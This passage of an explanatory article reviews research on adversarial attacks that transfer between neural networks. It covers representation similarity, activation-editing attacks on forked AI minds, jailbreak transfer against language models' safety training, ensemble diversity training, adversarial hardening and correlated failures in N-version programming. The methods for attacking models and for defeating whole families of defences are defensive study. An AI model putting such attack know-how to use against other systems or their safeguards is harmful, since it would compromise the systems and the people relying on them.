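4. Train a new network on pictures made this way, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Nearly all the labels in this training set look wrong to a person. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network still labeled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. A small part of this accuracy may have come from traces of visible features that the alterations happened to add.

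A stricter version rules that out by giving every picture in a category the same wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned what the animals in these pictures look like would then call every ordinary dog a cat. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in real photographs of cats. On a reduced version of ImageNet, networks were right 87.9% of the time with the first training set and 64.4% with the stricter one.

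In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made pictures that contained mainly the features used by a network hardened against attack. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these pictures were considerably resistant to attack, even when their architecture differed from the hardened network's. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the features in its training data.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested transfer on five architectures. The researchers trained each one on the stricter set of mislabeled pictures, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. They also measured how often attacks on that ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the mislabeled pictures. Shared fragile features would produce this result, although five architectures is a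 small sample.

If this explanation is right, CKA can fail to distinguish robust features from fragile ones, just as it can fail to distinguish cat ears from cat tails. Training from a new seed would also help little, because the fragile features would still be in the data. People may use such features slightly too, since altered pictures have a small effect on their choices.

### Weaknesses that belong to one network

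Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that were designed not to transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Varied training should help against bugs, because another network would have different weights. But an attacker who wanted to defeat a whole population would look for fragile features instead.

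*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as the features of natural images, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This is a harder test than accuracy on one task. The answer matters more for the theory of what networks learn than for security, since an attacker only needs the networks to use these features.

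*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on how networks store features. A layer of 100 units can represent many more than 100 features if most of those features are absent from any given input. The features then have to share units, an arrangement called superposition. As a result, each feature slightly activates others, which is called interference.

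Suppose the "dog" feature overlaps with 100 other features, each by 0.05. An ordinary picture might contain three of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.15 to "dog", and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses this. An attacker could instead activate all 100 at a strength of only 0.2, which adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, far above the threshold.

On this account, an attack will transfer if two networks have arranged their features with similar overlaps, and learning the same features would not be enough. Training from a new seed might therefore offer some protection, unless similar data lead networks to similar arrangements. Both explanations could be true of different attacks, so measuring how much protection a new seed gives requires testing networks that differ only in their seed.

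### The same function with different representations

Before running such a test, Isha Gupta and colleagues worked out in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* what to expect from two networks that always give the same answers but represent inputs differently. They distinguish input-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which edit the network's activations.

The first network's output is

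f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its activation vector for the input x, and w is the list of weights that turn those activations into an output. In network A, w is (1, −1). The second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is a table of numbers that mixes the units in some reversible way. When the second network multiplies its weights by its activations, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, and the output is again w · φ(x). Network B is an example, with a Q that swaps the two units.

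An input-space attack transfers fully between these networks, because they give the same output for every input, altered or not. This is true for any reversible Q, even one that stretches the representation so unevenly that CKA is low.

A representation-space attack adds an edit, δ, to the activations. It changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), so the share of the effect that transfers is

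R = (w · Qδ) / (w · δ)

If R is 1, the edit has the same effect on both networks. If R is 0, it has no effect on the target, and if R is negative, it strengthens the answer the attacker wanted to weaken. For A and B, R is −1, because the edit that lowered A's output by 3 raised B's by 3.

Gupta and colleagues then supposed that Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and that the attacker uses the most effective edit of a given size. R is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In a layer with many units, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is almost always close to zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

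√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of units. For a layer of 512 units, this is √(2 / 1,608), or about 0.035. The edit typically keeps about 3.5% of its effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. The chance that it keeps even a fifth of its effect is below 1 in 10,000. In a layer of 4,096 units, which is a common width for language models with seven or eight billion weights, the average is about 0.012.

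In this model, an attacker could make up for the loss with an edit about 28 times as large, but would have to guess which direction to push. Converting the edit would require a record of the target's activations, and anyone with that much access could probably attack the target directly.

The two rotated networks would have a CKA of exactly 1 and share every nearest neighbor. Two networks can therefore be perfectly similar by these measures even if almost no representation-space attacks transfer between them.

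### Ten classifiers that differ only in their seed

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on ten ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds to about 95% accuracy. They took 20 pictures from one category and looked for a single change that would make a network put all of them in a particular wrong category. They added the change to the pixels in some attacks and to the activations at one of four layers in others. They built each attack on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tried it on others.

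The pixel attacks worked about as often on the new networks as on the ones used to build them, or slightly less often. The activation attacks worked on their source networks but mostly failed on the others. Only attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there. Larger changes made an attack stronger on its source networks but did not improve transfer, and neither did building it on more networks.

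This agrees with the mathematics better than one might expect, given that the ten networks did not compute identical functions and differed by more than a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are more complicated than their model. Kapoor and colleagues had also found that individual units in convolutional networks partly correspond across seeds. The rotation between such networks is therefore not completely random, and some transfer of activation attacks would not be surprising.

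The pixel attacks matter more for copied minds. A new seed could in principle have produced networks like C, which could resist the attack that fools A, but in this test it evidently did not, at least for this type of attack. If future minds behave the same way, training a thousand of them from different seeds would offer little protection against altered inputs.

### Why forks may be exposed to both kinds of attack

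Different seeds protected the ten classifiers against most edits to their activations. Forked copies may lack this protection. At the moment of copying, the two networks have identical activations, so Q makes no change and R is 1. Later training lowers R only if it rotates one copy's representation relative to the other's.

Gupta and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal representations remain after light fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a small Llama language model on three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving a version every 200 steps, which gave them 13 models. They ran 100 passages of text through each one. For any two of these variants, the activation vectors for the same passage had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of less than 26 degrees. For pairs of separately developed language models, the average was below 0.05, which means the vectors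 were nearly perpendicular. Representation-space attacks transferred consistently among the 13 variants but hardly at all between separately developed models.

CKA would not have shown this difference reliably. It was above 0.99 for the variants, but it also reached 0.99 for some of the separately developed pairs. To tell whether an edit to one mind would work on another, an owner needs a measure that is sensitive to rotation, such as cosine similarity between corresponding activations.

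Forked minds would therefore probably be exposed to both input-space and representation-space attacks, but this is an inference. The fine-tuning lasted only 800 steps, and forks that spent years learning different things might diverge more. Kwok and colleagues found that copies of language models sometimes end up in different loss basins. In the image classifiers that Arakelyan and colleagues tuned from shared backbones, attacks transferred less well when the owner had retrained all the weights.

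The two kinds of attack would also come from different people. Anyone who can send a mind a message or show it a picture can try an input-space attack, but editing activations generally requires control of the software or hardware on which the mind runs, which a dishonest operator or a successful hacker might have. The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. Some systems let a language model see by converting each picture into activations, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that pictures then act more like edits to the model's activations than like its normal input.

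### Whether similarity predicts transfer

The comparison of seeds and forks covers networks that are either very alike or, by the relevant measure, not alike. Designers would also want to know whether attacks partly transfer between partly similar networks. In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Vu, Li and colleagues found that they do in vision models, where more similar networks were more vulnerable to attacks built on one another.

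In their 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues described the link in causal terms and extended it to attacks on language models' safety training. In the published 2026 version, they report only an association, and only for vision models. This narrower claim is still useful because they varied how much the networks' data and tasks overlapped, which allowed similarity and transfer to vary more widely than among networks that all learned the same task from the same pictures.

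Klause and Bunzel looked for the same relationship in 20 publicly available convolutional networks and did not find it consistently. They tried 14 attacks on every pair and compared each pair's average CKA with how often the attacks transferred. They found some sign of a correlation for the smaller networks and the DenseNet family, but none for the ResNet and RegNet families, and no single attack showed a correlation across all the networks.

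The data were unlikely to reveal a link between similarity and transfer. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and eight of the 14 attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average after transfer, which left little room for similarity to make a difference. These rates were also higher than the 87% average on the networks for which the attacks had been built. Transfer normally weakens an attack, so the success rates may include pictures that the target networks would have mislabeled anyway, or mistakes with other causes unrelated to the attack.

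Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree, a simple prediction program, to estimate how often attacks would transfer. Its predictions were accurate for some types of attack, but those included attacks whose success rates hardly varied, which are easy to predict. Its inputs included the number of layers in each network as well as the networks' similarity, so it could have relied on size instead of similarity.

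Size seemed to matter in these experiments. The largest RegNet was the most vulnerable target for all 14 attacks, with an average success rate of 87%, while SqueezeNet, a small network, was the least vulnerable at 68%. Attacks built on simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best. If the same held for digital minds, an attacker could practice on small ones and then attack larger ones, and the target's vulnerability might matter more than its similarity to the mind used for practice. This is only a possibility, because the doubts about the success rates apply here too.

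Comparisons of transfer can also depend on how researchers set the size of an attack. *FlyHack* (2026) examines 50 models that share one wiring diagram of a fly's visual system, alongside six convolutional networks. When the researchers scaled each attack to its source network, 15% transferred from one fly model to another, compared with 29% between convolutional networks of the same size with different seeds. When they gave every attack the same size limit, 61% transferred between fly models and 50% between the convolutional networks. The figures for convolutional networks come from only 24 outcomes per method, so neither ranking is reliable.

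The fly models are also among the closest things yet built to a brain emulation. If a scan captured a brain's wiring but not the strength of every connection, researchers might have to fit the missing strengths by training, and could repeat this to produce different minds. If those minds resembled the fly models, many attacks of a fixed size would still carry over from one to another. This is a large extrapolation, because the models cover only a small part of a fly's brain.

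*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input an attacker can exploit in each network. Classifiers hardened against attack were more alike in this respect than ordinary ones, and attacks transferred more strongly among them, even across architectures. This kind of comparison may predict transfer better than CKA because it directly measures how networks respond to altered inputs, whereas CKA is normally computed on unaltered ones.

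### Correlation and cause

Similarity between networks' representations could reliably correlate with attack transfer without causing it. Networks with overlapping training data may learn the same fragile features, which would both make their representations more alike and let attacks transfer. In that case, making the representations look different without changing which features the networks use would not protect them against altered pictures.

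Experiments that deliberately change how similar networks are give better evidence. *Disrupting adversarial transferability in deep neural networks* (2022) argues that attacks transfer because separately trained networks extract closely correlated features. When a penalty added during training reduced this correlation between two networks, attacks transferred less well. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 20 open models, attacks on language models' safety training transferred better between models with more similar representations. Transfer also increased when the researchers deliberately made models more similar.

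These experiments make it less likely that the correlation is an accident of which networks researchers compared. But training that changes a network's representations usually also changes its answers to some inputs, and the change in answers could be what weakens or strengthens the attacks. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the representations of a group of networks while keeping their answers to altered inputs equally alike.

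In the extreme case, two networks that compute the same function share every weakness to altered inputs, however different their representations are. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that similarity of function and similarity of representation do not always occur together in deep linear networks, which use only weighted sums. The two autoencoders that stretched their codes differently are a small example.

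Networks can therefore share a weakness to altered inputs without having similar representations, and networks like C show that similar representations don't guarantee a shared weakness. Similarity may still be a useful warning sign, since networks that represent ordinary inputs similarly often respond similarly to altered ones. It is more directly connected to whether representation-space attacks carry over, provided that the measure of similarity takes account of rotation.

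To protect a population against altered inputs, designers would need to change how the minds respond to those inputs. Minds that do the same job have to agree on most ordinary inputs, but they need not make the same mistakes on the unusual ones an attacker would choose. Designers could check whether the change had worked by trying attacks built on some of the minds against the rest, but this would cover only the attacks they thought to try.

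## Training networks to have different weaknesses

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 image-classifier architectures by how well pictures altered to fool one network also fool another. A new random seed did little to change which pictures fooled a network. Changing the architecture made networks more different than changing the seed, the learning rate or the weight decay. However, a designer who copies an existing mind can't easily give the copies new architectures.

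Another option is to train several networks together and penalize them for sharing weaknesses. Researchers developed the main methods between 2019 and 2021 to protect ensembles, which are groups of networks that average their answers. An attack that fools only one member may not change the group's final answer. Copied minds would often act alone, but the same training could help them if it stopped one attack from working on them all.

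### Different second guesses and different gradients

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), which rewards networks for favoring different wrong answers. They define diversity as

diversity = det(MᵀM)

where M has one column for each network, and det is the determinant. Each column lists the probabilities that the network gives to the wrong labels, scaled so that the column has length 1. With two networks, the diversity is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their columns. Suppose both networks are 90% confident that a photograph shows a cat. If one gives the remaining 10% to "dog" and the other gives it to "deer", the diversity is 1. If both give it to "dog", the diversity is 0.

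Pang and colleagues proved that this reward has no effect on its own, because the best solution is still for every network to be completely certain of the right answer. ADP therefore also rewards the group for being less certain on average. The networks can all still be right about ordinary pictures. Pang and colleagues expected fewer attacks to transfer because the networks' most likely mistakes would differ.

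But networks can have different second guesses and still rely on the same fragile features. The definition also limits the size of the group. A task with ten categories has only nine wrong labels for each picture, so the diversity of a group of ten or more networks is always zero.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used gradients instead. A network's gradient for a picture shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise the network's error, so it tells an attacker which way to shift every pixel. If two networks' gradients point in the same direction, the same shifts will harm both. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore added a penalty to the usual training objective:

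penalty = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

Here gₐ and g_b are the gradients of networks a and b, and the sum runs over every pair in the group. Two networks can have opposite gradients, with a cosine of −1, but the gradients in a large group can't all be opposite to each other. In a group of 1,000, the most similar pair must have a cosine of at least −0.001, so training could do little better than make the gradients perpendicular.

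The method seemed to work at first. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained groups of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with pictures altered to fool separately trained groups. Under the most successful of five attacks, an ordinary group classified 8.6% of the pictures correctly, while a group trained with the penalty classified 50.0% correctly. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, the group trained with the penalty was right only 11.7% of the time.

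*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) later trained a group of three networks with each method and built attacks against one member at a time. With ADP, 60% to 70% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. With gradient diversity training, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

### Teaching each network to resist the others' fragile features

Yang and colleagues' own method, DVERGE, works on the fragile features directly. It has four steps:

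1. Take two training pictures, such as a cat and a dog.
2. Alter the cat slightly, until one network's activations at some layer are as close as possible to those it produces for the dog. The picture still looks like a cat to people, but that network will tend to call it a dog.
3. Train every other network in the group to call the altered picture a cat.
4. Repeat this with each network in turn as the one whose activations guide the changes.

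This reverses the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues gave such pictures the label "dog" and so taught a new network the fragile features.

In symbols, let x be the dog, xₛ the cat and yₛ the label "cat". If hⱼ(z) is network j's activation vector for a picture z, the altered picture is

xⱼ′ = the z that minimizes |hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)|²

where no pixel of z may differ from xₛ by more than ε. Network i then learns by minimizing

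E[Σ L(fᵢ(xⱼ′), yₛ)]

where fᵢ is network i's output, L is its error, the sum runs over every other network j, and E is the average over pairs of pictures and choices of layer.

No network trains on pictures altered to fool itself. Each one can therefore keep some fragile features, which help it classify ordinary pictures, as long as the other networks don't use the same ones.

In a group of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was modestly lower. Groups of three, five and eight networks scored 91.3%, 91.9% and 91.1%, compared with 93.9%, 93.9% and 94.4% for ordinary groups of the same sizes.

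Training can therefore produce differences that a new seed does not, but it separated the networks' weaknesses less reliably in larger groups. When Yang and colleagues trained five networks with the largest value of ε they tried, 79% of attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. They did not explain this, and they used a smaller ε for their main results with five and eight networks.

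Low transfer between members also didn't stop an attacker who could use all of them at once. When Yang and colleagues built attacks on a whole group of three, with the same limit of 0.03, the group's averaged answer was right for only 2.2% of pictures. Attackers without access to the group could make their attacks more effective by training their own DVERGE groups. The three DVERGE networks were right 51.0% of the time against attacks built on ordinary networks, but only 23.8% of the time against attacks built on other DVERGE groups.

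It is unclear how well DVERGE would work on forked minds. Yang and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning might be enough, because they started from networks that had already finished ordinary training and transfer fell early in the additional training. But their networks came from different seeds. Two exact copies would have the same fragile features, so each would learn to resist its own weaknesses as well as the other's, and without some random difference they would stay identical. Designers would probably have to make the forks differ in some other way first.

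### Why different gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains mathematically why gradient diversity training is weak. A gradient describes only what happens immediately around a picture. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients there and still make the same mistake a little farther away, if their gradients change direction quickly. The paper proves that, for an attack aimed at a particular wrong label,

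probability of transfer ≤ (e₁ + e₂) / [m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. Here e₁ and e₂ are the two networks' average errors on ordinary pictures, as the training objective measures them. The lowest error either network has for the attacker's chosen label, before any change to the picture, is m. The size of the attack is ε, the greatest steepness of the gradients is B, and the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients is S. The last quantity, β, is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change from one picture to a nearby one, so a smooth network has a low β.

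Suppose e₁ and e₂ are 0.1, m is 4, and ε and B are 1. For smooth networks with β = 0.5, the limit is 13% if their gradients are parallel (S = 1) and 11% if they are perpendicular (S = 0). For less smooth networks with β = 1.5, it is 25% even if their gradients are perpendicular. These are upper limits, not predictions, but they show that perpendicular gradients guarantee little without smoothness.

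TRS (transferability reduced smooth training) has two penalties. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between two networks' gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. The plain cosine would be lowest when the gradients are opposite, and the networks would then contradict each other. The second is the size of the steepest gradient that the training program can find near each picture. Penalizing it makes the networks smoother.

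The paper also retests the earlier methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of pictures that each group classified correctly when the attacker had full access to the group and could change each pixel by up to 0.02. One attack changes the picture in a single step, and the other refines the change over 50 steps.

| Training method | One-step attack | Fifty-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.1% |
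| Gradient diversity training | 19.2% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients without smoothness | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% |

ADP did almost as well as DVERGE under the weak attack but gave no protection under the strong one. Perpendicular gradients alone gave no protection either. TRS did best under the strong attack, but an attacker with full access could still defeat it on most pictures. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced TRS, so it may favor that method. The networks in all these experiments were also small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would work on large models.

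### Do hardened networks share more weaknesses?

Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a network, repeatedly alters pictures to fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly. This makes the network stop relying on fragile features, whereas DVERGE divides those features among the members of a group. If few robust features are available, hardened networks may all rely on the same ones.

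*If you've trained one you've trained them all* reported the first evidence that networks with different architectures trained on ImageNet become more similar as they are hardened. Jones and colleagues compared the networks on pictures altered to contain only the features that one network uses. Jones's companion article adds that a hardened architecture became more similar to every other one, however much the other was hardened.

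*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found much the same with another test, which measures whether two networks ignore the same changes to a picture. The researchers trained four architectures from two families, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 with two seeds each. Ordinary ResNets ignored many of the same changes as each other, but hardened networks did so even across the two families.

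The 2025 follow-up, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim with four similarity scores on three sets of pictures. On full ImageNet, all four scores rose with hardening. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbor score rose reliably on ordinary pictures. Similarity rose on all three sets when the researchers altered the pictures as in the original study.

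The hardened networks agreed with each other on ordinary pictures less often than ordinary networks did. This may be partly because hardening lowers accuracy, which gives networks more opportunities to make different mistakes. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced that layer in each ImageNet network with a new one trained on the same representations, the networks agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did. Disagreement that comes from the last layer may offer little protection against an attack that corrupts the shared representation.

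Attack tests are more direct evidence of shared weaknesses than similarity scores. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label transferred better when they came from a slightly hardened network. Against VGG16, a standard network, the success rate rose from 40.0% to 78.8%. Strongly hardened networks were worse sources of attacks on ordinary networks, but the more hardened the source was, the better its attacks worked on other hardened networks.

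*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested this more broadly. The researchers trained hardened versions of 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they built attacks on eight smaller networks and tried them on 16 larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Half the networks in each group were hardened. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

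| Attack built on | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks built on a hardened network lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 6 points more than attacks built on an ordinary network did, and that of hardened targets by about 35 points more. The larger difference for hardened targets is what one would expect if hardened networks share weaknesses.

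The absolute figures are less informative because Awad and colleagues hardened the networks against changes of up to 2 brightness levels but attacked them with changes of up to 16. The hardened networks they list also mislabeled at least 30% of unaltered pictures, and the results include these mistakes.

### Smaller attacks and a different result

The July 2026 study *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that changes of 16 levels are too large for a test of shared weaknesses, because they can degrade a picture so much that networks fail even if they share no particular weakness. Its main tests limit changes to 4 levels and use 500 pictures that every network in the comparison classified correctly before the attack.

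With this limit, attacks rarely transferred between hardened classifiers. The researchers tested four architectures with a standard attack that is not designed to transfer. It fooled the network it was built on 14% to 42% of the time, and the other hardened networks 1.4% to 13.6% of the time (5.8% on average). The researchers still describe transfer as stronger among hardened networks than among ordinary ones, because they divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. For example, attacks on one hardened network fooled another 13.6% of the time, and direct attacks on that second network worked 42.0% of the time, so the ratio is 0.32. Ratios were much lower for pairs of ordinary networks.

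The ratio measures how much of a network's remaining weakness other networks share, and it was higher for hardened networks. The raw rate measures how often a transferred attack succeeds, and whether it was higher for hardened networks depended on the attack. With the standard attack, the average rate was 2.8% for ordinary targets, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, and 5.8% for hardened ones. With the strongest attack designed to transfer, the averages were 14.3% and 5.9%. Hardened networks can therefore share more of their weaknesses and still be safer, because they have fewer of them.

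A test of systems that answer questions about pictures is closer to the case of forked minds. The four systems shared one language model but used different versions of the network that processes the picture: the original CLIP and three copies that earlier researchers had hardened by different methods. Attacks built on the original almost never fooled the hardened copies (0.6% of the time at most). Even direct attacks on the hardened copies succeeded only about 13% to 14% of the time, and attacks built on one hardened copy fooled another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. Hardening therefore removed nearly all of the ancestor's usable weaknesses, but the copies shared about half or more of those that remained. Part of this overlap could come from the shared language model, although sharing it was evidently not enough to make attacks on the original transfer.

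If future forks behave like these copies, hardening would protect them well against an attacker who has only their ancestor, but less well against one who learns to defeat one of the hardened forks.

The study shows how a better attack can defeat a whole family of defenses. It tested eight programs that clean a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Averaged across these eight defenses and the classifier without any cleaning, an attack that ignored the cleaning programs succeeded 25.7% of the time. An attack that took account of a ninth cleaning program succeeded 80.4% of the time, although the attacker used none of the eight to design it. Every system used the same classifier, so the result shows that varied defenses may not protect identical minds, but it doesn't show that separately trained minds would fail together.

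### Harder to defeat or less likely to fail together

Hardening makes each mind more difficult to defeat, but the weaknesses that remain are similar across minds. Training for difference can stop an attack on one mind from working on the others, though each mind is still easy to defeat. Which is better depends on how often attackers can defeat a hardened mind. The shared weaknesses may not matter much if attackers rarely succeed. But if they succeed reliably, a population of hardened minds may be little safer than one of exact copies, and separate weaknesses would be more useful.

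Yang and colleagues tried to get both benefits by combining DVERGE with adversarial training. The table compares groups of eight networks on CIFAR-10. In both kinds of attack, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03.

| Training of the eight networks | Unaltered pictures | Attacks built on ordinary networks | Attacks built on the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
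| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

The combined group was more accurate than the hardened one on ordinary pictures and slightly better at resisting attacks from outside. But it was worse at resisting direct attacks on the group, and its disadvantage grew with the number of networks. With three networks, the combined group scored 44.1% and the hardened group 48.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to networks' limited capacity, since learning varied fragile features leaves less room for robust ones. Against weaker direct attacks, with changes of up to 0.01, the combined group did slightly better than the hardened one at all three group sizes.

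The combination therefore provides some of both benefits with three to eight networks, but it loses several points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and some resistance to strong attacks. These figures describe the group's averaged answer, so they don't measure how often an attack on one hardened member would defeat another, which is what matters for minds that act alone.

All of these methods would be difficult to extend to a large population. In DVERGE, every network learns from pictures altered for every other network, which makes 56 combinations for eight networks and 999,000 for a thousand. Even with three networks, training took 10.5 hours instead of one. A designer could instead train eight minds to have different weaknesses and make 125 copies of each. If the eight shared no weaknesses, an attacker would need eight attacks instead of one to defeat 90% of the thousand. The population's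 score on the measure that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose would rise from 0.001 to 0.008, still far below the 0.9 that a thousand separately vulnerable minds would score.

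## How shared difficulty turns into joint failure

Copied minds trained to differ usually fall between exact copies, which all fail together, and minds whose failures are unrelated. Software engineers have studied such partly shared failures since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification without communicating, and the system runs every program on each input and adopts the majority answer. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes the same arrangement for AI models that differ in architecture, training data or starting weights. How much voting helps depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

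### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test comes from Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from a thoroughly tested reference program's.

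Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they tested whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the program with more failures failed every time the other did. Knight and Leveson blamed a gap in the programmers' knowledge of geometry, not the specification.

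They also warned that results from one small program might not apply to others. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment on the same specification with 48 programs that AI systems had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

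Redundancy still helped in both experiments. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. With the AI-written programs, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the 387.

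### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained joint failures by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly produced version fails on input x. A version could be a program by a randomly chosen programmer or, to extend the idea to digital minds, a mind trained from a random seed. The result follows in three steps:

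1. For a given input x, two separately produced versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, the probability that both fail is E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability (E[θ])². The variance of θ adds to this probability, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, even versions whose makers never communicated will fail together more often than independence predicts.

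Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two randomly chosen versions would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too, compared with 0.5% if failures were independent.

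The gap grows quickly with more versions. If failures were independent, ten versions would all fail with probability 0.005¹⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The true probability is 0.5¹⁰ × 0.01, or about one in 100,000. Ten versions are still far better than one, but anyone who assumed independence would overestimate the protection by a factor of 10¹⁸.

These figures apply to a system that keeps working as long as one version gets the right answer. If the system follows the majority instead, extra versions don't help in this example, because on a hard input a majority of any odd number of versions fails half the time, as often as a single version does. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers. That share would be zero in this example.

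If 60% of versions failed on the hard inputs, voting would make failure on those inputs more likely. A majority of three versions would fail on them 64.8% of the time, and the rate would approach 100% as more versions voted. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting can't be worse on average than a single version as long as no input causes more than half of all versions to fail.

The numerical examples use values of θ that were judged plausible, because no measurements from real programs were available. In one example, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a system that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 are needed.

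### Versions made by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the methods to differ, for instance in programming language or testing procedure. If a version made by method A fails on x with probability θ_A(x), and one made by method B with probability θ_B(x), then

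P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

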